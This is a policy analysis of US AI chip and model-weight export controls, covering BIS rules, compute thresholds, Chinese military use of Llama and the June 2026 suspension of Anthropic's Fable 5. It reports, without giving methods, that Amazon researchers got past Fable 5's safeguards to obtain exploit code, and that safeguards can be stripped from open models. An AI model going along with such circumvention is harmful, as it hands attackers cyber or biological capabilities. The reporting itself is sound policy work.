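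Published weights were exempt at any size. BIS called this its general practice and cited a July 2024 report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. BIS also said it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it assessed the best open models as less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had better, unpublished algorithms. It decided that, "for now", the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study the safety of open models and work on defenses against cyberattacks, small companies had built leading translation tools with them, and governments could examine them for dangers. Citing the NTIA report again, BIS wrote that the government would keep monitoring open models and consider what to do if the risks grew.

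The exemption also weakened the control on closed models. A closed model needed no license if it scored below the best published model on widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal it when a better model was free. This is sensible, but it let any developer in the world narrow the control by publishing a stronger model. BIS accepted in advance that 4E091 would cover almost nothing if someone published a model as good as the best closed ones.

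BIS also let developers modify open models with up to 2 × 10^25 operations of additional training, and more in some cases, before the result could fall under 4E091.

BIS deleted 4E091 along with most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, without replacing it. The deletion is weak evidence of what officials thought about weights, because they were removing an unpopular rule that dealt mostly with chips. But it matters for the capability-denial reading that 4E091, the one control aimed directly at a model's abilities, never restricted an export, while the chip controls on China were in force before it was issued and stayed in force after it was deleted. Supporters of that reading can answer that developers guard their closed weights anyway, for commercial reasons.

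### The H200 rule: half as many as America

The January 2026 rule for China limits both the quality and the quantity of chips. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples and kept the presumption of denial for anything faster. The limits do not rise over time as those in the Diffusion Rule did, so the eligible chips will fall further behind the best American ones unless BIS amends the rule.

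Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 100,000 H200s, Chinese customers may receive up to 50,000. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so 50,000 of them would add up to about 790 million TPP, the most that the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed a country like India over three years. A year later, BIS, which had once refused to allow even single chips to go to China, was willing to consider exports of that size there.

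The cap keeps American buyers ahead by at least two to one in each product, however large the totals become. It is also not based on how many chips any particular training run or weapon requires. BIS also prohibited delays to American orders and required that production for China not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

Other conditions concern who uses the chips. The buyer must screen its own customers and control remote access for both training and inference, and the exporter must list any remote users from eight places, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. None of the conditions in BIS's summary forbids the buyer to train a frontier model, so an approved Chinese internet company could put all its H200s in one cluster and train one.

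This fits poorly with the training-capacity reading, unless the aim is only to keep China's capacity smaller than America's. It doesn't fit the argument about small quantities much better. In 2022 BIS had written that military-civil fusion made it hard to tell military from civilian purposes, but now it was relying on sellers and buyers to tell them apart.

### Working through 12 million TPP

The remote access rule has the only fixed limit on total computing power in the China controls, so it is possible to compare the number with actual training runs. In H100s, the limit of 12 million TPP is

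12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Dividing the TPP by 16 gives the speed at 16-bit precision for any chip, here 750,000 trillion or 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. If the chips average 40% of their maximum, then in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. A developer that used 8-bit numbers throughout might finish in about five years, but by then the model would be badly out of date.

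To finish such a run in 90 days, a developer would need about 510 million TPP, more than 40 times the threshold. Leading American developers do not usually publish the size of their training runs, but BIS's forecasts in the Diffusion Rule give some idea of the scale. BIS expected a cluster one generation behind the frontier to have 4.27 billion TPP by the end of 2026, about 350 times the threshold. Any one buyer could have had 26.9 million TPP each year without a license. That is more than twice the threshold, yet BIS described it as well below what frontier training needs.

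Older models and models that needed less computation are closer to the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which would take 760 H100s about four years. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. It used H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, so 760 of either chip would need about five months. The threshold is therefore too low to be useful for frontier training, but not far below what one very efficient developer needed for a strong model in 2024.

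If BIS had wanted only to stop frontier training, it could have set the limit 20 times higher and still left a wide margin. Two reasons for a lower limit are that developers also use chips for experiments and for running models, and that a Chinese company could rent from several operators. The threshold applies separately to each data center or linked group, so ten unconnected operators could each rent the company 700 H100s without a license. Those chips would be nearly useless for one big training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but quite good for running models for customers. A low threshold limits how much computing power a company can assemble from separate operators.

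Above the threshold, BIS reviews license applications case by case and does not presume denial. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centers already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The low threshold and case-by-case review may be partly a way for BIS to find out who is renting what. How strict the rule turns out to be will depend on decisions BIS has yet to make.

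On the other hand, the threshold is too high for someone who believes that even small quantities are dangerous. BIS will probably refuse a Chinese company that applies to import one chip above the H200 limits, but the company can rent hundreds of them in a third country without a license. BIS might answer that an operator can still cut off a customer who rents chips, which is impossible once the chips are in China.

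BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". This judgment about uses fits the capability-denial reading, since better video recommendations are not a capability the Pentagon fears. It also fits a narrow version of the training-capacity reading, in which only large general-purpose models matter. But the exemption weakens the rule as a limit on total computing power, because a company that moves its recommender system to rented chips in Thailand can use the chips this frees at home to train a language model. BIS apparently accepted this to spare ordinary commerce.

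### Which reading fits which feature

| Feature | Reading it fits better |
|---|---|
| No minimum quantity for China (2022) | Capability denial, if the feared uses need few chips |
| Performance density test | Training capacity, since it stops buyers from combining many small chips |
| Diffusion Rule limits set a year behind the frontier | Training capacity, though for other countries |
| Controls on chipmaking machines | Training capacity, unless BIS hoped to end production |
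| 4E091 | Capability denial, for as long as nobody publishes an equal model |
| Exemption for published weights | Training capacity |
| 50% cap on H200-class chips | A weak form of training capacity, a relative lead |
| 12 million TPP threshold | Training capacity in part, but far below frontier runs |
| Exemption for recommender systems | Capability denial, or a narrow form of training capacity |

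The exemption for published weights is the feature hardest to reconcile with the view that the rules target existing capabilities. But BIS had practical reasons for it, and a regulator that wanted to stop publication might still have decided that it could not. The limits tied to cluster size are the best evidence that the rules target the capacity to train new models, but BIS never enforced them.

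Some features of the rules fit neither reading. If a Chinese company wants 5,000 H200s for its own data center in China, BIS reviews the application case by case. If the data center is in Malaysia, BIS presumes denial, because the January 2026 rule loosened the policy only for users located in China and Macau. But if the company rents the chips from a Malaysian operator, the review is case by case. The company could train the same models and acquire the same capabilities in all three cases, and American officials could probably inspect the chips more easily in Malaysia. The most likely explanation is that different officials wrote the rules at different times to solve different problems.

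Putting a data center in the United States makes even more difference. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so export controls don't apply to them.

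## If the aim is to deny particular capabilities, do released weights defeat it?

Released weights do defeat the aim for some capabilities. A Chinese military laboratory that downloads a model good at finding software flaws will have that ability for as long as it keeps the file, and chip restrictions cannot take it away. But many of the uses that worry US officials depend on things a released model does not contain, and for other uses the laboratory may already have had a model just as good. Most of the strongest released models now come from Chinese companies, so Washington could not keep them from China even if it stopped every American release.

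### The argument in steps

1. The United States restricts chips because it wants to keep certain AI capabilities out of China's hands.
2. China needs the chips only to make models that have those capabilities.
3. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model gives China the finished product.
4. Nobody can recall published weights, so China keeps the capability whatever happens to its supply of chips.

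*China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a version of this argument. Meta had committed to publishing ever more capable models, and the think tank warned that releasing models with serious military uses would "let China leap-frog to the state of the art overnight". It still expected chip controls to hurt China more each year, as Nvidia's chips improved and Chinese developers made do with older ones, but it feared that Meta would give this advantage away.

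An article in Just Security draws a more pessimistic conclusion from similar premises. It accepts that export controls can buy time and still impose real costs in areas such as chipmaking equipment. But it calls them "unlikely to lead to success" in deciding who leads in AI, because released models and the people who adapt them are now spread around the world.

The conclusion follows if all four steps are true. The weakest step is the claim that China needs chips only to make models, because several of the uses BIS listed in 2022 require the chips themselves.

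### Which feared uses can a released model serve?

A released language model is of little use for designing a hypersonic missile, as it is for the nuclear weapons calculations that BIS cited in 2022. Engineers simulate the flow and heating of air around the missile, then check the results in wind tunnels and test flights. A language model could save them some time by helping to write and debug the simulation software, but a country with a large weapons program already has programmers who can do that.

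Cyberattacks are at the other extreme. A model that can find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it provides most of the capability as text, and the attacker can test the code immediately on a private copy of the program. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use released weights for such attacks. Safeguards are not much of an obstacle, because MacCarthy (2026) says in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that users can sometimes strip them from a released model in minutes. An attacker using a closed model has to get past the developer's filters every time, and the developer can close the attacker's account.

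Knowledge about weapons is harder to judge. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models often exceeded human experts in biology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test of military knowledge by the Law Reform Institute. Working with an expert in US arms export rules, the institute asked public models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that the rules would probably restrict in at least one category. The testers did not check the information's accuracy by building anything, so the test shows that models will offer such details but gives little evidence about whether the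 details would work.

Those were closed models, but released ones can answer similar questions. MacCarthy writes that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and that the model answered.

This kind of help matters most to people who have no experts of their own. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* similarly observes that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may rely more on released ones. A terrorist group was never going to train a frontier model, so chip controls did little to stop it. If a release helps such a group, the harm is serious, but the release does not undo anything the chip controls on China had achieved.

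### What Chinese military researchers built with Llama

Chinese researchers have published an example of a military use closer to office work. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six researchers had adapted Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool meant to collect and process intelligence and answer questions that arise in operational decisions. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research body. Pomfret and Pang call the original model Llama 2, but the release date they give, February 2023, belongs to the first Llama, as does the training corpus of a trillion words and word fragments that Cheung (2024) mentions in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. ChatBIT was therefore probably based on the first version,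 with 13 billion weights.

The researchers trained this model further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Cheung describes a cheap method for such work, called low-rank adaptation. Instead of changing the original weights, the developer adds small tables of new numbers beside them and trains only those. In a model of this size, one large table of weights might have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. The developer could leave it alone and train two thin tables of 5,120 × 8, which together have

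2 × 5,120 × 8 ≈ 82,000 numbers,

or about 0.3% as many. This is why a shortage of advanced chips hardly affects a laboratory that only wants to adapt a model.

The evidence that ChatBIT worked well is thin. According to Cheung, it beat Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of the same Llama model, on two standard scores, BLEU and ROUGE. These measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so a model can score well by sounding like its training material. In one of the researchers' examples, Vicuna answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory incorrectly, while ChatBIT correctly described the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, which an analyst could have found on the laboratory's website.

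Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of word fragments used to train most models. Meta had an interest in playing the case down, and the comparison is misleading because Meta had already done the expensive training. The Chinese researchers needed only enough examples to specialize the resulting model, and the capability-denial argument is that releasing weights allows exactly this. Pineau had better reason to doubt that the researchers had gained much, because a small amount of extra training could not make a weak model strong.

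Cheung also describes a more ambitious experiment, in which researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to help a simulated aircraft jam enemy radar. The language model chose the general settings, and specialized programs trained by trial and error reacted to the opponent's moves. In one simulation, the combination raised the jamming program's score by about 25–31%. The researchers had defined the score themselves, and a simulated radar is easier to fool than a real one. Still, the experiment suggests how a general model can be useful in a specialized system run mostly by other software. Cheung also reports that the arms maker NORINCO was studying Llama 2 for simulated troops in training exercises, and that police researchers in Zhejiang province were looking at using Llama to summarize reports.

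None of this establishes that the Chinese military was using a Llama model in operations. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the army already had one "deployed", but the ChatBIT researchers had not said whether their tool was in service, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do. The case is better evidence that Meta could not enforce its license restrictions. Cheung called such restrictions "paper tigers". Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorized, but it had few ways to stop such use.

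### How much does a release add?

Released models usually trail the best closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading released models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. With a gap like that, a laboratory that relies on downloads can expect to get a new capability months late, so denying it the closed model only delays its access. A few months can be valuable in cybersecurity, because companies can use the better model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. The delay matters much less for summarizing foreign news reports, which a model several years old can do adequately.

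Before a military gains much from a model, it also needs its own data, secure computers, trained staff and commanders who trust the results. More than a year after the first Llama appeared in February 2023, the ChatBIT researchers were still describing strategic planning and command decisions as uses to explore in the future. But a model that China trained itself would need the same preparation. The preparation therefore delays the military's use of a capability, but the release still supplies that capability.

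A stronger objection is that a release should be judged by what it adds to what people can already get. The NTIA used this test of "marginal risk" in the report that BIS cited when it exempted published weights. *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, from Just Security, applies similar reasoning. Another release may add little danger if comparable models are already free or the rival has its own, but it may add a lot if the new model can do something dangerous that the others can't, such as help design a biological weapon.

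On this test the Llama case looks minor. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed out in November 2024 that the model behind ChatBIT was not very powerful, and that the Chinese DeepSeek-V2.5 already rivaled a much larger version of Llama on most benchmarks. The military researchers could have switched to a Chinese model without losing anything. However, what Meta's release added depends on how Llama compared with the models China had in early 2023, rather than late 2024, and the gap may have been larger then.

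The test also misses cumulative gains when regulators apply it to one release at a time. Suppose each new model scores 10% higher than the last free one on some measure of a dangerous skill. A regulator could approve every one as a small addition, yet after ten releases the free model would score 1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 times as high as at the start. To avoid this, the regulator would have to compare each release with what would be available if earlier developers had also held back, which is much harder to estimate.

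### What changes when the strongest released models are Chinese?

When Reuters wrote about ChatBIT, the worry was that the Chinese military would download models published by American companies. According to Hedlin, most of the capable released models were Chinese by September 2026, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. An American ban on publishing weights would not have kept any of these models from China.

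It is also harder to say that a release defeats the controls when a Chinese company trained the model. If Moonshot, for example, trains a model that is good at cyberattacks, China has that capability as soon as training ends. Releasing the weights then spreads it to other Chinese laboratories and to countries such as Russia and Iran. If the controls were meant to deny China the capability, they would already have failed when Moonshot trained the model.

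American releases can still matter if they are better than the Chinese ones. Meta has kept a recent model, Muse Spark 1.1, closed, but MacCarthy reports that the company plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Those weights would help China only if the model can do something that Kimi K3 and its rivals cannot. A US regulator would have to keep updating that comparison as Chinese companies published new models.

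The Chinese government could also restrict releases. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster notes that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing has not yet settled how to balance the two. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reports that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including released models. Such restrictions could keep future models in China, but not those already released.

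Some American measures target the use of Chinese models. An article in Lawfare says an annual defense bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, and that seven senators asked the Commerce Department to scrutinize Chinese models the way the government had dealt with Huawei's network equipment. These steps take no capability away from China, though they may protect Americans from hidden flaws or dependence on a rival's products.

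### Proposals in Congress

The obvious remedy for someone who accepts the capability-denial argument is to control the weights as well as the chips. In 2024 Congress considered the ENFORCE Act, which, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, would have authorized export controls on AI models that make it substantially easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. Meta lobbied against the bill because the government might use it to block future releases. The foundation took this as a tacit admission that Meta meant to publish dangerous models. That is a bold inference, since a company might oppose a vague power over its products whatever it planned to publish.

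In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, who with Elizabeth Warren had blamed weak chip controls for DeepSeek's success, introduced a much broader bill than the ENFORCE Act. According to Just Security, it would have banned exporting any AI model to China or importing one from China, including open models. The ENFORCE Act's criteria were based on what a model could do, which closely fits the view that controls aim to deny particular capabilities. Because Hawley's bill considered only a model's destination or origin, it would have covered a translation program as well as a model that could plan a cyberattack.

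A developer that publishes weights would find it very difficult to block only Chinese users. It would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded them, and any approved user could pass on a copy. Just Security argues that such checks would destroy open access while doing little to stop theft or the use of intermediaries, and would not address misuse by Americans. It proposes that developers assess each model under independent oversight, share the most dangerous ones only with vetted researchers and publish the rest. Withholding the most dangerous models would deny their capabilities to almost everyone, not just to users in China.

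The White House moved away from controls on released models. In August 2025, its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the administration opposed them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). He wrote that policymakers in Washington had been "debating a ban on open weight models" a year earlier.

### The June 2026 directive

The US government's most direct attempt to deny an AI capability concerned two closed models. On June 9, 2026, the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including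 Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The letter was an almost pure case of capability denial, since it concerned access to an existing model and had nothing to do with chips or anyone's ability to train another one.

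The letter's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about sales that might benefit foreign military intelligence. The second rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreigner. The Commerce Department had also never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. And it treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier advisory opinions on computing over a network. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

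On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

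Anthropic's main objection was that the ability was already widely available. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot. If this is right, switching off Fable 5 did not deny Chinese users the ability, because they could get it from a Chinese company. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its tests are not neutral evidence, but it named the models, which would let others repeat the comparison.

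*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That is plausible, but the government may also have lifted the controls because it had obtained what it wanted, a new filter and promises of cooperation. The argument about availability is also weaker for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model, and that the Amazon technique had not exposed those abilities. A control on Mythos 5 could therefore deny capabilities that were not available elsewhere, at least until another developer caught up.

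The order also showed that a government can withdraw a closed model within hours, which it cannot do with published weights. But foreign customers noticed this too. According to a Lawfare article, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defense contractor Palantir urged customers around the world to use open-weight models to keep control of their own systems. If many customers follow that advice, fewer will depend on models that the government can withdraw.

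### What can export law do before publication?

Joe Khawam, a lawyer at the Law Reform Institute, spent more than a decade in the State Department's legal office, where his work included advising on export controls, according to his Just Security profile. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". He begins with the June directive, which applied to models that their developer still controlled.

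Timing also matters because US export rules largely exempt published information, meaning information that the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. They do so because controlling it would be futile. Publishing a model's weights may therefore exempt them from the rules as well as make them impossible to recall. Before publication, BIS has more options. It could require a license for models above some threshold, as it did for closed weights in the Diffusion Rule, or write to a single company, as Lutnick did. Mayer Brown suggests that it could also list models with certain technical features in a temporary category for newly controlled items, so that all developers would know in advance which features concern the government.

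To use any of these powers in time, officials would need to know what a model can do before its developer uploads it. The Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy, who thinks they should be included. A licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

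MacCarthy is more optimistic than most about restricting models after their release. He points out that most users download released models from websites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could reach all of these companies. A ban would make a dangerous model less convenient for ordinary users and perhaps for some criminals. It would not affect a Chinese military laboratory that already had the file and its own servers. MacCarthy acknowledges that companies and data centers outside American jurisdiction are the real problem, and he proposes cooperating with China to deal with them.

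For now, American officials have little direct influence over what Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai publishes. They can try to make it harder for these companies to train the next model, which the chip controls do if they work.

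## If the aim is to limit training capacity, what do released weights leave in place?

Released weights leave the shortage of chips in place. A Chinese laboratory that downloads a strong model still needs a large cluster to train a better one, and in a year or two the downloaded model will be well behind the frontier. If the United States mainly wants to limit China's ability to keep producing frontier models, a release temporarily narrows the American lead but does not defeat the controls. This assumes that new models keep mattering more than old ones, and that nobody keeps releasing the weights of newer models.

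### Why a good model loses its value

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to sort images into categories with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips did more computing per dollar and better algorithms needed less computing. This seems to weaken export controls, since a rival with few chips will soon be able to afford what only the leader can afford today.

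Pilz and colleagues agree that this happens and call it the access effect. But the improvements also let the leader train a better model with the money it was already spending, which they call the performance effect. In their notation,

performance = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts an investment of i dollars into a number of operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Chips and algorithms both improve over time, so performance rises for every value of i, large or small.

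Suppose three developers spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million on their largest training runs, and a model that can find serious flaws in operating systems costs $1 billion to train. Only the first developer can afford one. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the second can too, but by then the first can spend its $1 billion on a model that would previously have cost $10 billion, and it will be the first to discover any new abilities that appear at that level. According to Pilz and colleagues, the leaders pull further ahead than this in practice because they raise their budgets faster than others and keep their best methods private. Their paper is about companies, but the same reasoning applies to countries if a chip shortage limits what one country's developers can train.

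The performance effect can disappear once models do a task almost perfectly. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. Face recognition is close to that point, which matters because surveillance was one of BIS's main concerns in 2022. A police force that already recognizes faces reliably does not need next year's model. In other fields, a model's value depends on being better than an opponent's. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading and lawsuits, and computer security is similar because attackers compete with defenders. Biology may be the worst case, since even a much better model might not find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design. So the claim that capabilities age quickly holds for only some of the uses that worry officials.

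Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the controls had become more important, while many people took DeepSeek's success that month as proof that chips mattered less than they had thought. The company had reported training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts that this and the low price of R1 sent technology stocks plunging. In Amodei's hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train can do 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million can do 40%, and one that costs $100 million can do 60%. If someone discovers a method that is twice as efficient, the 40% model costs $5 million. He argued that companies spend the saving on training a more intelligent model because it is worth so much to them.

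Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. He judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with that trend or a little above it. In his view, V3 was what one would expect from a skilled company with a fair number of chips, and the only surprise was that a Chinese company had done it first.

DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, but Amodei did not believe the controls "were ever designed" to stop purchases of a few tens of thousands. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, and that a country could hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $100 billion. This view treats the controls purely as a limit on training capacity, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's concern about even small quantities in China. Amodei was describing a purpose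 he found sensible, and his company competes with DeepSeek. He also did not discuss in the essay the fact that anyone could download R1.

Critics replied that scarcity makes engineers inventive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers were learning to do more with less. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's results to better memory management and synthetic data, and argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, answers that developers also need chips to discover better algorithms, because they must test many ideas to find a few good ones.

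Amodei instead answered that American companies would soon apply DeepSeek's methods on larger clusters. They can do this most easily if Chinese developers publish what they learn. DeepSeek did, which probably helped the companies with the most chips. Anthropic now reports that Chinese laboratories are starting to withhold their best models. If they also keep their methods secret, American developers will have to rediscover those methods themselves.

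### The Bucy report: know-how before products

U.S. officials had a similar argument in the 1970s about Soviet access to American technology. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) advised the Pentagon on what to keep from communist countries. It is known as the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, who led the task force that wrote it. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and semiconductors, and concluded that detailed knowledge of how to design and manufacture products was by far the most important thing to protect.

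The task force ranked 17 ways in which technology moves from one country to another. Building a complete factory for the buyer was among the most effective, and selling a product without maintenance data was among the least. The task force found that engineers who took a product apart rarely learned how to make current versions of it. Releasing know-how, by contrast, was "an irreversible decision" that gave the receiver a base for many further gains. The task force also wanted tight control of what it called keystone equipment, such as the one special machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary ones.

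A downloaded model is much like the finished product. It gives the laboratory the result of a training run, but not the training data or the record of failed experiments. A large cluster of AI chips is more like the keystone machine, especially for Chinese developers, who already have much of the know-how. By this comparison, selling a rival a cluster is more serious than letting it download a model.

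A laboratory can copy a released model as often as it likes and adapt it, whereas a Soviet institute that acquired an American computer had only that one machine. Releasing a model is therefore irreversible, just as the Defense Science Board thought transferring know-how was. The board's task force told officials to judge each product by its "intrinsic utility", meaning what the buyer could do with it, and to keep controlling products of direct military significance. By that standard, a model that is very good at breaking into networks might need a license even if the buyer learned nothing about training from it.

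Members of the task force and its panels came from Boeing, Intel and other companies that stood to gain from freer product sales, which is a reason to treat their advice with some caution. But they also recommended stricter limits on foreign factories and on licenses that included teaching, both of which made companies money.

The part of the report most useful for released weights is about how long a technological lead lasts. The task force called such a lead "extremely perishable" because a country that is behind can draw on ideas that have spread from elsewhere as well as its own work, while the leader has to find each step itself. When two countries were on the same path, the task force wanted officials to compare what the receiving country would gain immediately from a transfer with what it would eventually achieve without it.

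### How many months is a download worth?

For AI models, a simple formula gives a rough version of that comparison. Let g be the factor by which the training compute of the largest American runs grows each year, and let R be the compute gap, the ratio of US computing power for AI to that available to Chinese firms. If both countries use the same share of their chips for their largest run, China's largest run is 1/R the size of America's. China will reach the present American size after L years, when its own growth has made up the difference:

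g^L = R, so L = ln R ÷ ln g.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement and an end to H200 sales would double the gap, R, in 2027 from 6 to 12. With g = 4, L is 1.79 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.29 years, or 15.5 months, if R = 6, and 21.5 months if R = 12.

Now suppose that a developer releases a model that is *a* months behind the frontier. Without the release, China would have trained its equal L months after the frontier reached that level. The download therefore puts China ahead of its own training by

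L − a months.

Here *a* is how many months the model trails the best closed models on the day of the download, so even a newly released model can be three months behind. A model three months behind is worth 12.5 months if the gap, L, is 6 months, and 18.5 months if it is 12. If *a* is larger than L, China already has a model as good and gains nothing.

Tighter chip controls thus make each release worth more to China. At g = 4, every doubling of the compute gap adds six months to the value of a download, because China would otherwise have had to wait that much longer to train an equivalent model. This is a problem for anyone who wants to restrict chips strictly and ignore weights, since by the Defense Science Board's comparison, the case for examining releases closely gets stronger as chip controls work better.

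Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times.

| Yearly growth (g) | Lag in months, R = 6 | Lag in months, R = 12 | Value of a 3-month-old model, R = 6 | Value of a 3-month-old model, R = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 18.5 |
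| 2.5 | 23.5 | 32.5 | 20.5 | 29.5 |

Growth in training compute may well slow. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the longest worthwhile length, about nine months, around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, a yearly growth factor of 5 falls to 5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI notes that once that share stops rising, their computing power can grow only about as fast as total chip production. The table includes a growth factor of 2.5 because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has lately grown at that yearly rate.

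Slower growth makes the lag longer in months, but that does not mean China has fallen further behind. A lag of 23.5 months at the slower rate and one of 13.4 months at the faster rate both correspond to a sixfold difference in compute, because each month of slower growth adds less compute.

The formula makes strong assumptions. It treats the gap as constant, although Rhodium expects it to change a good deal by 2030. It also assumes that China divides its chips among companies and tasks the way the United States does. If Beijing pooled several companies' chips for one training run, China's largest model could be closer to the frontier than the country's total computing power implies.

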